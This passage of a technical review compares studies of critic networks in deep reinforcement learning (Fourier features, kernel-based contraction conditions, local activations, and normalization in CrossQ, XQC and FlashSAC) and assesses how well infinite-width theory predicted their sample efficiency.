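Li and Pathak ran fitted Q-iteration on a small gridworld with 256 states and five actions, where they could compare the learned values directly with Q∗. They varied the number of gradient steps in each round. The plain network's values rose to orders of magnitude above the true average of about 15, and returns dropped at the same time. The Fourier network's values either converged to the right size or grew much more slowly.

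These results support the claim that a Fourier critic is more stable than a plain one, but not the contraction theorem's explanation for it, since the stable critics started at a σ where the kernel condition fails by a wide margin.

### The case for sharper critics

Yang, Ajay and Agrawal reached almost the opposite diagnosis in *Overcoming the Spectral Bias of Neural Value Approximation*. They think plain critics underfit real detail in the value function, and that a more local kernel speeds up fitting and reduces interference between states.

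The paper's motivating example has a single state variable between 0 and 1, a reward equal to the state, and two actions. Each action moves the state according to a random piecewise linear function with ten kinks. The optimal value function is far more jagged than the reward or the dynamics because each backup composes the dynamics with itself. If the dynamics have a slope of 4, the reward has a slope of 16 in the current state after two steps and 1,024 after five. Discounting by 0.99 per step barely reduces these slopes. The measured high-frequency share of the optimal value function grew with both the horizon and the discount factor γ.

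A four-layer ReLU network with 400 units per layer missed most of this detail after 400 epochs of training. The same network also underfit when Yang and colleagues trained it directly on the true values, so bootstrapping was not the cause. Tripling the depth did not help, but training for 2,000 epochs did, so the network could represent the function but was slow to learn it. A Fourier network fitted the values in 400 epochs.

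Brellmann, Filliat and Frehse (2023), in *Fourier Features in Reinforcement Learning with Neural Networks*, found the same underfitting on a version with two kinks, even with four layers of 4,096 units. When they fed their networks fixed cosines of the inputs instead of trainable ones, DQN became more sample-efficient on three of four small tasks with discrete actions and did no worse on the fourth. The hidden layers also became more selective. On Acrobot, a measure of how many hidden units respond to both of two different inputs fell from 0.49 to 0.05.

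On DeepMind Control, Yang and colleagues found that Fourier networks improved SAC on the more complex tasks and matched the baseline on the simpler ones. The robots with the most inputs tended to benefit most. The Fourier agent also matched the plain baseline with a quarter as many critic updates on a walker task and a sixth as many on the four-legged running task, where this cut run time by 32%.

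Their main text describes only minor losses on seven of eight tasks without a target network, but the appendix results below are weaker.

| Outcome without a target network | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Fourier critic matched its earlier performance | finger turning, quadruped walking |
| Fourier critic learned, but less well | cheetah, walker and quadruped running |
| Fourier critic failed to learn | hopper, humanoid, acrobot |
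| Plain critic failed to learn | all eight |

On quadruped running, the Fourier critic's error first grew large and then fell. Yang and colleagues could not explain this, and it is hard to reconcile with an update that contracts at every step.

The two groups got different results with PPO, an on-policy algorithm that learns mostly from returns it has just observed. Li and Pathak saw no consistent gain from Fourier features. They had expected this because PPO depends less on bootstrapping. Brellmann and colleagues saw large gains on all five robots they tried. However, they retuned the learning rate for their Fourier networks, while Li and Pathak kept the baseline's settings, so these results don't show whether the benefit depends on off-policy learning.

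### Low frequencies at the start, high ones at the end

Li and Pathak recommend low frequencies and Yang and colleagues recommend high ones, yet both methods improved SAC on the same benchmark. They measure frequency in different units, which explains much of the apparent contradiction. Li and Pathak's layer takes sines and cosines of 2πB·x, where the entries of B start with standard deviation σ. Yang and colleagues add a random phase to W·x and take the sine, where the entries of W start with standard deviation πb/d, b is a bandwidth setting, and d is the number of inputs.

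Mavor-Parker and colleagues convert between σ and b/d by equating 2πσ with πb/d. Applying this to the settings in each paper gives the initial spread of the input weights.

| Robot | Critic inputs | Li and Pathak | Yang and colleagues | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 19 | 0.0063 | 0.00050 | 13 |
| Walker | 30 | 0.0063 | 0.00010 | 60 |
| Humanoid | 88 | 0.063 | 0.000036 | 1,800 |
| Quadruped, running | 90 | 0.063 | 0.0000035 | 18,000 |

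Yang and colleagues argue for high frequencies, but they started their robot critics at much lower ones. On the walker, if each input is about 1 in size, the argument of a typical sine in their critic varies by only 0.0006 radians, out of 6.28 for a full cycle, so the layer is almost constant at first and its small variation is linear. In their one-dimensional toy problem, they tried bandwidths between 1 and 5, which give several radians across the state space. The local kernel in that example therefore does not describe their robot critics at the start of training.

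These frequencies cannot stay this small during training. In Yang and colleagues' printed code, the trainable weights start with a spread of b/d, which is about 0.00003 for the walker and 0.000001 for quadruped running. At a learning rate of 0.0001, Adam's first step moves a weight by roughly 3 times that spread for the walker and 90 times for quadruped running.

Mavor-Parker and colleagues tested both explanations by putting each type of Fourier layer in the critic of a SAC agent, leaving the policy network plain, and varying the initial frequency. Over a wide range of low initial frequencies, both types beat or matched the plain critic early in training. Performance fell sharply when the initial frequency was very high. After training, the frequencies had reached about the same level wherever they started. On the walker, b ended at about 2, which is 2,000 times the value Yang and colleagues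 started from. Li and Pathak's reported final σ of 0.05 converts to a b of 3, so their critic's frequencies grew about fiftyfold to reach nearly the same level. In their critics for camera images, σ rose further, to about 0.5.

The trained critics ended with a b of 2, a higher frequency setting than the initial values at which performance collapsed. Li and Pathak plausibly suggest that smoothing protects an agent from noisy targets early on, when it has little data, and that later it has enough data to learn finer detail. Mavor-Parker and colleagues measured returns early in training and frequencies at the end, so their experiment cannot show whether a critic was still smooth when it gained its lead.

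They also tested whether the trained Fourier critics were smoother than plain ones, as Li and Pathak had expected from the infinite-width kernel, by adding random noise to the observations at test time only. At a medium noise level, agents trained with Fourier critics did no better than those trained with ReLU critics, and sometimes did worse. On quadruped running after 900,000 steps, the ReLU agent's return was about 400 and the Fourier agent's about 250, although the Fourier agent did better at low noise. The critic does not choose actions at test time, so the noise must have lowered returns through the policy, which had learned from the critic's finer detail.

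The first layer's outputs confirm that the Fourier features were more sensitive. Under medium noise, they moved 2.8 times as far as ReLU features on average, and their effective rank was 5.2 times as high. (The headings of the two tables appear to be swapped, since one lists impossible ranks below 1.) In Li and Pathak's earlier gridworld experiment, however, the Fourier critic had the lower rank and was more stable, so rank is a poor guide to which critic will learn.

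Weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero and so limits the growth in frequency, recovered part of the lost robustness. Under medium noise, Fourier agents with weight decay were comparable to plain agents without it on six of eight tasks, and early in training they were ahead on the humanoid and on quadruped running. But when the plain agents also used weight decay, they matched or beat the Fourier agents on every task.

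### Critics designed to be local

The Fourier experiments change the kernel only indirectly, through frequencies that move during training. Lan, Vasan and Mahmood (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning by Reducing Forgetting with Elephant Activation Functions*, built locality into the network. Their activation function is a bump,

h/(1 + |x/a|^d),

with height h, width a and a steepness d. A hidden unit responds only if its input lies inside the bump.

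In the kernel of a network with one hidden layer, the output weights contribute the overlap between the hidden units' activations at the two inputs, and the hidden weights contribute an overlap between the slopes of those activations. A network with sparse activations can therefore still generalize widely if the slopes overlap. A tanh unit, for example, outputs zero at zero, where its slope is largest. The bump is designed to limit both overlaps, since its outputs and slopes are close to zero over most of its range.

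Lan and colleagues prove that, for infinitely steep bumps, the kernel between two inputs is exactly zero if every hidden unit's input differs by more than 2a between them. With 1,000 randomly initialized units, even bumps with a full width of a thousandth of the typical difference would meet this requirement less than half the time. In practice the overlap can still be small without being zero. In samples of 32 transitions taken during DQN training on ten Atari games, the normalized inner products of the loss gradients for different transitions stayed near zero with the bump and were clearly larger for some pairs with ReLU. At γ = 0.99, the kernel condition would require the off-diagonal entries for a sample of this size to average below 0.00016 of the diagonal, which is far too small to see on a heat map.

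The more local critics clearly helped DQN. On four small tasks, they kept their performance when Lan and colleagues shrank the replay buffer from 10,000 transitions to as few as 32, while critics with other activations lost much of theirs. On Atari, with a full buffer of a million transitions, the bump had a higher average score than ReLU on eight of ten games, including Amidar (912 against 309) and Frostbite (6,001 against 3,074). The advantage mostly disappeared in Rainbow, a stronger agent with several other improvements, where the bump scored higher on five games and lower on five.

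In continuous control, Lan and colleagues compared the bump with ReLU in SAC on six simulated robots, with ten runs each.

| Task | Bump compared with ReLU |
|---|---|
| Hopper, Walker2d, Ant, Reacher | about equal |
| HalfCheetah | slightly worse |
| Swimmer | much better |

Shrinking SAC's buffer to 10,000 transitions produced no clear winner either. Lan and colleagues used one setting of the bump for all six robots, and the best width on Atari ranged from about 0.1 to 1.2 across games, so tuning might have improved the results. Still, if interference between state-action pairs were the main limit on SAC's sample efficiency, a more local critic should have helped on more than one of the six robots. A weakness of the comparison is that Lan and colleagues changed the activation in SAC but showed the gradient measurements only for DQN.

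The next actions may explain the difference between Atari and robots. An Atari agent chooses among a few actions, and one network evaluates all of them at each state. The buffer also contains most next states, because they are the starting states of later transitions. A robot's next action is almost never in the buffer, so its value depends entirely on generalization, and a local critic gives up some of that generalization.

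Surdej and colleagues also found that flexible activations were riskier in continuous control. On MetaWorld, with ten critic updates per environment step, their trainable activations produced extreme outputs and severe overestimation, even with layer normalization. On Atari, outputs did not explode even with 32 updates per step. They fixed the problem by forcing the activation to decay to zero for large inputs, as the bump does. This removed the explosions and, combined with periodic network resets, performed about as well as ReLU with resets.

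How much detail a critic should learn also depends on the task. *Beyond ReLU* (2025) gave DQN a first layer of Chebyshev polynomials, which oscillate faster as their degree rises. On CartPole, a simple balancing task, degree 4 did best and performance collapsed at degree 8. On Acrobot, a harder swing-up problem, degree 8 led to the better final policy.

### Explaining the mismatch

Li and Pathak give three reasons why the large σ in their contraction proof performed badly in practice. The proof assumes the buffer contains every possible transition, which is impossible in a continuous space. Training also uses random batches instead of the exact average update, and a contraction is not necessarily sample-efficient.

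Missing coverage is the best-supported explanation. If it is the cause, a large σ should work well when the data include every state. Li and Pathak created a 64 × 64 gridworld with narrow paths between squares of lava and fitted networks to its exact Q-values. The plain network blurred neighbouring squares together so badly that an agent could not follow the paths. A Fourier network of the same size with σ = 3, which is 3,000 times the setting for the walker, reproduced the values exactly.

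Two experiments on Mountain Car, a control problem in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill, compared high-frequency features with ReLU networks. Yang and colleagues trained on a full grid of positions and velocities, and the high-frequency features recovered the ridges of the value function better than ReLU networks did. Mavor-Parker and colleagues trained on a checkerboard of the same state space and tested on the squares they had left out. Their high-frequency network fitted the training squares more precisely than the ReLU network but was wrong on the held-out squares, which the ReLU network predicted well. The two studies used different networks, and Mavor-Parker and colleagues did not tune theirs, but the reversal is what one would expect if local kernels need dense data.

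Random batches explain less, because with plain gradient steps the average over all possible batches is exactly the update in the theorem. Sampling adds noise without changing the average direction. That noise may still favour a small σ. A critic that pools 100 independent noisy targets reduces their noise tenfold, whereas a critic that behaves like a table can only average the targets for each state-action pair separately. The added-noise experiment fits this account, but it compared Fourier networks with plain ones rather than small σ with large σ. Varying the batch size at several values of σ would be a more direct test.

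The experiments also show a gap between contraction and sample efficiency. Under a contraction with fixed data, extra updates can only bring the values closer to the fixed point. When Yang and colleagues increased the number of updates per environment step, the plain critic's performance improved on walker running but collapsed on quadruped running. The agent kept collecting new data throughout, so this was not a direct test of the fixed-data case. Lan and colleagues' SAC results also point to this gap, since a design that makes the critic more local left returns unchanged on most robots.

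### Infinite-width predictions in trained networks

Some predictions of the infinite-width analysis held in these experiments, while others failed or came out reversed.

| Prediction | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A larger σ makes a network learn fine detail sooner | Held for images, the lava gridworld and the toy problem | right in direction; the two-layer kernel requires a σ up to 100 times too large |
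| Plain ReLU critics generalize too broadly to be stable on their own | Plain critics failed on every control task without a target network | right in direction |
| The initial σ sets the critic's frequencies throughout training | Different starts ended at similar frequencies | wrong |
| A small initial σ gives a critic smoother than a ReLU network | Features and policies were more sensitive to noise after training | wrong after training; untested early on |
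| A large σ makes updates contract, so the critic should be stable | The stable Fourier critics started with a small σ, and returns fell as σ rose | reversed in continuous control |

The prediction about fine detail held on problems with fixed data, and the prediction about plain critics held on the simulated robots. The predictions failed only where an agent trained for a million steps, gathered its own data and moved its frequencies far from their initial values. Li and Pathak's small σ was still useful, although the theory behind it describes at best the start of training.

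## What improved sample efficiency on continuous-control benchmarks

Most of the agents that now lead on simulated robots are versions of SAC with wide ReLU critics, and none of the leading agents rely on local critics. Their designers improved them by changing how they normalize the network, which loss it minimizes and how often it trains. In developing three of these agents, CrossQ, XQC and FlashSAC, researchers tracked weights, gradients or the curvature of the loss, but not the neural tangent kernel K.

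### More updates from the same data

An agent can learn more from the same experience by training on it more. The update-to-data ratio is the number of critic updates per new transition, and standard SAC uses 1. At higher ratios, critics tend to overfit their early data. To counter this, some researchers train an ensemble of critics, and others periodically reset the networks, which then relearn from the replay buffer.

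CrossQ, which Bhatt and colleagues published in 2024, has no target network and uses batch normalization in the critic. Batch normalization subtracts the batch mean from each unit's output and divides the result by the batch standard deviation. On a standard set of simulated robots, CrossQ used one update per transition and beat methods that used up to 20 updates.

Palenicek, Vogt and Peters (2025), in *Scaling Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning with Batch and Weight Normalization*, found that CrossQ did not scale reliably on harder tasks. Raising the update-to-data ratio from 1 to 5 hurt performance on one simulated dog task, made little difference on another, and helped on humanoid walking, but only enough to match SAC.

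The critic's weights also grew faster at the higher ratio. In a layer followed by batch normalization, the length of the weight vector does not affect the output, but a longer vector turns less with each update. If the weights are c times as long, the gradient is c times smaller, so a plain gradient step turns them only 1/c² as far. An Adam step, whose length hardly depends on the size of the gradient, turns them 1/c as far. With weights ten times as long, Adam at a learning rate of 0.0001 therefore has an effective learning rate of 0.00001. Palenicek and colleagues kept the effective rate stable by rescaling the weights to length 1 after every update, which they call weight normalization.

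They tested the resulting method on 25 tasks, with ten seeds and a million environment steps each. At five updates per transition, it was competitive with BRO, a strong baseline that uses ten updates and resets its networks five times. It had about 600,000 parameters, compared with BRO's 5 million. But BRO's batches are half as large, so both methods draw about 1,280 stored transitions for each new one. In their ablations, removing weight normalization caused the largest drop in performance, and on MyoSuite, a benchmark of simulated human muscles, it often prevented learning.

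Palenicek and colleagues also restored the target network. This made no significant difference on MyoSuite, but on DeepMind Control removing it hurt performance nearly as much as removing weight normalization did. They leave the reason open, but it could be the discount factor, which was 0.95 on MyoSuite and 0.99 on DeepMind Control. The kernel condition, for example, allows off-diagonal entries five times as large at 0.95 as at 0.99. Their experiments did not vary the discount factor within a benchmark, so they do not test this explanation. In *Actor-Free Continuous Control via Structurally Maximizable Q-Functions* (2025), a similar change to a different agent sped up early learning on Walker2d and left the final return about the same.

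They also measured value error with a method that Chen and colleagues introduced in 2021, comparing the critic's estimates with the returns the policy collected. They found no clear link between the spread of the errors and learning. On one dog task, CrossQ with five updates failed to learn reliably although the spread stayed small. The measure covers only state-action pairs that the current policy visits, so it could miss large errors elsewhere, which a sup-norm bound would include.

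### The curvature of the critic's loss

The same group proposed a broader explanation in *XQC*, published in September 2025. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights, and its eigenvalues give the curvature in different directions. The Hessian's condition number is its largest absolute eigenvalue divided by its smallest. When this number is high, a step size small enough to be stable in the most curved direction makes slow progress in the flattest.

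The researchers trained 12 critics on one dog task, covering every combination of three normalization options (batch, layer or none), two losses, and weight normalization on or off. They computed the eigenvalues at 20 points during training. They then built XQC from the best combination and tested it on 55 tasks with its parts removed one at a time.

| Part of XQC | Effect on curvature in the 12 critics | Loss of return when removed from XQC |
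|---|---|---|
| Batch normalization | condition number about ten times lower, no extreme eigenvalues | largest (with layer normalization in its place) |
| Categorical loss | much lower condition number than squared error | second largest |
| Weight normalization | some improvement | smallest, but still substantial |

With the categorical loss, the critic outputs probabilities for 101 fixed values, and its estimate is the average of those values weighted by probability. It trains on the cross-entropy between these probabilities and the target's. The gradient with respect to the network's outputs has length at most √2, however wrong the estimate is, whereas with squared error it grows in proportion to the error. The paper also proves an upper bound on the condition number for the categorical loss, but the proof assumes a weight penalty that XQC does not use.

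XQC used one set of hyperparameters for all 55 tasks with state inputs. Measured by the area under the return curve, which reflects both learning speed and final performance, it matched or beat Simba-V2, BRO, MR.Q and an earlier CrossQ variant from the same group on all four benchmarks. Averaged over all tasks, it performed about as well as Simba-V2, its closest competitor, with about 4.5 times fewer parameters and a fifth of the computation. It also matched or beat DrQ-v2 on most of the 15 tasks with camera images, with the largest gains on humanoids. The BRO results came from a smaller version with two updates per transition, so they do not show how XQC compares with the full algorithm.

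### Conditioning and contraction

For a squared-error loss with fixed targets, the main term of the Hessian is the average of ∇Q(x)∇Q(x)ᵀ over the buffer. If the buffer holds n equally likely pairs, the nonzero eigenvalues of this term are those of K divided by n. If the diagonal entries of K are also equal, the kernel condition keeps every eigenvalue of K within a fraction (1 − γ)/(1 + γ) of the diagonal entry, so the condition number is below 1/γ, or about 1.01 at γ = 0.99. The condition numbers of the critics in the 12-way comparison differed by factors of ten or more, so most of them must have been far above this bound.

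A low condition number does not imply contraction, however. The approximator that gives two states the values θ and 2θ has a single weight, so its Hessian has one eigenvalue and a condition number of 1, but it diverges in the earlier example when γ exceeds 5/6. Conversely, a tabular update contracts whenever the buffer contains every state-action pair and the step size is small enough, but its condition number is at least 1,000 if one pair is a thousand times rarer than another.

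Batch normalization can bring a critic closer to the kernel condition without meeting it. Suppose the kernel matrix K for 1,000 state-action pairs has 1 on the diagonal and 0.23 everywhere else, which is the infinite-width value for perpendicular inputs and two hidden ReLU layers. K then has one eigenvalue of about 231, which corresponds to raising all values together, and 999 eigenvalues of 0.77. Its condition number is 300, and each row's off-diagonal sum is about 45,000 times the limit at γ = 0.99. CrossQ applies batch normalization just before the output layer, and this subtracts the average feature vector. Doing the same to the features behind the example kernel removes the large eigenvalue and leaves the other 999 equal to one another, while the output bias sets the overall level of the values.

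Each row of the centred kernel sums to zero, so the absolute values of the off-diagonal entries must add up to at least the diagonal entry, which is 199 times the limit. This calculation leaves out the bias and the gradients of the hidden weights. It also cannot fully explain XQC, which normalizes before the ReLU and performed better with that order, even though its final features are then not centred.

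### How better conditioning can speed up learning

If the targets are fixed, plain gradient descent with a step size of 1 divided by the largest eigenvalue shrinks the slowest part of the error by a factor of 1 − 1/κ per update, where κ is the condition number. Halving that part takes 7 updates at κ = 10 and 693 at κ = 1,000. A target network that moves 0.5% of the way towards the critic at each update lags it by about 200 updates, so a critic with κ = 1,000 would fall well behind its own targets. Adam reduces the effect of the condition number but does not remove it.

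The critic's effective learning rate must also stay stable throughout training. In XQC without weight normalization, it fell towards zero as the weights grew. With weight normalization but a squared-error loss, it rose about tenfold as the gradients grew. With weight normalization and the categorical loss, it stayed almost constant, so a step size that worked early in training still worked later.

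Faster fitting then changes the data the agent collects. The actor trains on the critic's estimates, so once the critic ranks actions better, the agent reaches better states sooner and stores transitions from them. The critic's next updates concentrate on the states the improved policy visits. This can happen even if the critic's largest error over all state-action pairs does not shrink.

An experiment on replay supports the last step. In *WarpSAC*, Wu, Tang and colleagues (2026) sampled recent transitions more often than old ones, using a method from their earlier work. With the smallest network they tried, this raised the return from 210 to 467 on humanoid running and from 627 to 924 on humanoid walking. The extra weight on recent data helped here, although with a tabular value function it would worsen the modulus if old pairs were already the rarest in the buffer. On easier tasks, the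 gain shrank as the network grew.

### How batch normalization fails

With batch normalization, a critic's estimate for a state-action pair during training depends on the other pairs in the batch. For example, suppose a unit's output before normalization equals the action. In a batch with actions 0 and 2, the mean is 1 and the standard deviation is 1, so an action of 2 becomes +1. In a batch with actions 2 and 2.2, the same action becomes −1. The contraction results are for a Q that is a function of a single pair, so they do not directly apply.

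Practitioners usually avoid this outside training by normalizing with running averages from earlier batches. In an actor-critic algorithm, it is less clear when to switch to running averages, because the critic is fitted to targets, used to compute those targets and used to evaluate the actor's new actions. Wang, Sudun and colleagues (2025) tested these choices separately in *An Investigation of Batch Normalization in Off-Policy Actor-Critic Algorithms* and found that using batch statistics when the critic evaluates the actor's actions was the most damaging.

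| Task | Return with batch statistics | Return with running averages |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper hopping | 77 | 279 |
| Quadruped running | 117 | 642 |
| Quadruped walking | 134 | 891 |
| Pendulum (higher is better) | −727 | −394 |

Wang and colleagues first suspected that noise from small batches was the problem, but larger batches and smaller buffers hardly helped. Adding stored actions to the batch did help, and with enough of them the agent matched or beat the version with running averages. They concluded that the critic had been trained on one distribution of actions and normalized on another. In CrossQ, the same mismatch often made training diverge. With discrete actions on three Atari games, the choice between batch statistics and running averages made little difference.

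They also trained an agent on a control problem with one state variable, one action variable and a known Q∗. With batch statistics throughout, the critic's estimates became biased towards the actor's current choices, and the actor then collected data that reinforced the bias. By the fourth epoch, the policy was nearly the inverse of the optimal one. Switching to running averages at that point no longer gave accurate values.

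Target critics caused a second problem. Learning failed if their running averages were never updated, because the averages no longer matched the changing weights. Copying the critic's averages only partly helped. CrossQ and XQC avoid the mismatch between current and next actions by passing both through the network in one batch when they fit the critic.

### Larger critics and fewer updates

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) reduced the number of updates in *FlashSAC*. They ran 1,024 simulated robots in parallel, stored up to 10 million transitions and trained networks of 2.5 million parameters on batches of 2,048. They made only two updates for every 1,024 new transitions according to the main text, or for every 2,048 according to the hyperparameter table.

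| Method | Updates per new transition | Batch size | Average times each transition is drawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| BRO | 10 | 128 | 1,280 |
| CrossQ with weight normalization | 5 | 256 | 1,280 |
| XQC | 2 | 256 | 512 |
| FlashSAC, one simulator | 1 | 512 | 512 |
| FlashSAC, 1,024 simulators | 2/1,024 | 2,048 | 4 |

Raising the ratio of updates to environment steps from 1 to 16 improved XQC's returns for a given number of environment steps. FlashSAC's returns for a given wall-clock time improved as the ratio fell. When simulation is fast, extra steps can take less time than extra updates.

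Kim and colleagues started from a plain critic and added, in order, residual blocks, batch normalization, normalization of the final features, the categorical loss with scaled rewards, and weight normalization. They tracked the norms of the weights, features and gradients on four robot tasks. As they added parts, the norms stayed bounded, the condition number fell at every stage, and the returns improved, though weight normalization gave only a modest gain. Because they added the parts in a fixed order, each part's measured effect depends on the parts already there.

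The categorical loss also keeps estimates between −5 and 5, because each estimate is an average of values in that range, but the estimates can still be wrong. If the diverging two-state example cut off next-state values at 5 when computing its targets, θ would settle at 2.7 for γ = 0.9, giving estimates of 2.7 and 5.4 when both true values are 0. FlashSAC also keeps a target network and two critics, so its stability does not come from the new parts alone.

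On 25 tasks with parallel simulation, FlashSAC was slightly better than PPO on low-dimensional robots and much better on humanoids and dexterous hands. FlashSAC trained for 50 million steps. PPO trained for 200 million, using about three times as much computation. Kim and colleagues also transferred policies to a real humanoid robot.

| Real-world task | FlashSAC training time | PPO training time |
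|---|---|---|
| Walking on flat ground | about 20 minutes | about 3 hours |
| Climbing stairs | about 4 hours | nearly 20 hours |

The two agents used the same reward terms with different weights, so the times also reflect tuning.

In *WarpSAC*, Wu and colleagues tested which of FlashSAC's stabilizers remain useful when data are plentiful. With one simulator, keeping weight normalization gave the best or most stable results on most tasks. With many simulators, removing it usually worked as well or better, and much better with small networks. Removing the second critic as well gave the best results on ManiSkill, a benchmark of simulated manipulation tasks, but was less consistent on a humanoid walking over rough terrain. The version without either, which also favoured recent data, improved the area under the return curve by 23.1% over FlashSAC on 14 parallel tasks. The version that kept both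 gained 4.5% on nine single-simulator tasks.

This pattern fits the coverage results, since a constraint on how the critic extrapolates should matter most when the buffer leaves many gaps. However, Wu and colleagues did not measure coverage, and their two settings also differ in simulators, batch sizes and tasks.

Larger critics remain difficult to train. *Module-Specific Training Strategies for Effective Network Scaling in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that neither a better architecture nor a better training regime was enough by itself to scale the critic. At about 3 million parameters, layer normalization was the most important part of the critic's architecture. For control from camera images, *V-Simba* (2026) reports large gains on 11 medium-difficulty tasks from replacing only the network in DrQ-v2, although the agent did not fully solve the harder tasks.

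### What return curves leave out

Benchmark comparisons usually change several parts at once. XQC differs from the group's earlier CrossQ variant in its loss, its depth, the order of normalization and ReLU, and its learning-rate schedule. Ablations help, but a part's effect depends on the rest of the agent. In the CrossQ variant, which used squared error and five updates, removing weight normalization hurt performance more than any other ablation. In XQC, which used the categorical loss and two updates, it hurt performance the least.

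Return is also a weak measure of value error, since it depends on how the critic ranks actions and on what the agent explores. The critics that scored highest in these studies may be more local than plain ReLU critics, or they may fit broad kernels faster, and return curves cannot distinguish the two. The XQC researchers already computed the Hessian at 20 points in each run, so a direct way to find out would be to compute the row ratio and SEEM, the eigenvalue test for divergence, on XQC's 12 critics.

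### Did theory guide these designs?

The best argument that theory helped improve sample efficiency concerns bounded features. Yue and colleagues showed in 2023 that layer normalization limits the kernel at inputs far from the data, and the theorem behind PQN uses bounded features to limit the instability from off-policy data. Kim and colleagues normalize the final features of FlashSAC because unfamiliar inputs could otherwise produce unbounded activations and destabilize bootstrapping. The XQC paper also chooses the algorithm's components by comparing their effects on curvature, and uses optimization theory to explain why the categorical loss helps.

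The evidence that theory came after practice is stronger for the choice of components. Hiraoka and colleagues were already using layer normalization in critics with high update ratios in 2021, before either of those analyses. Categorical critics date from 2017, and the XQC group combined batch and weight normalization before measuring any Hessians. The optimization theory that group used describes how quickly a critic fits fixed targets, but doesn't establish that successive targets approach Q∗.

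The convergence theory also does not predict which design learns fastest. PQN's convergence guarantee covers layer normalization with a weight penalty, but in XQC, replacing batch normalization with layer normalization caused the largest drop in performance, and adding weight decay made no significant difference.
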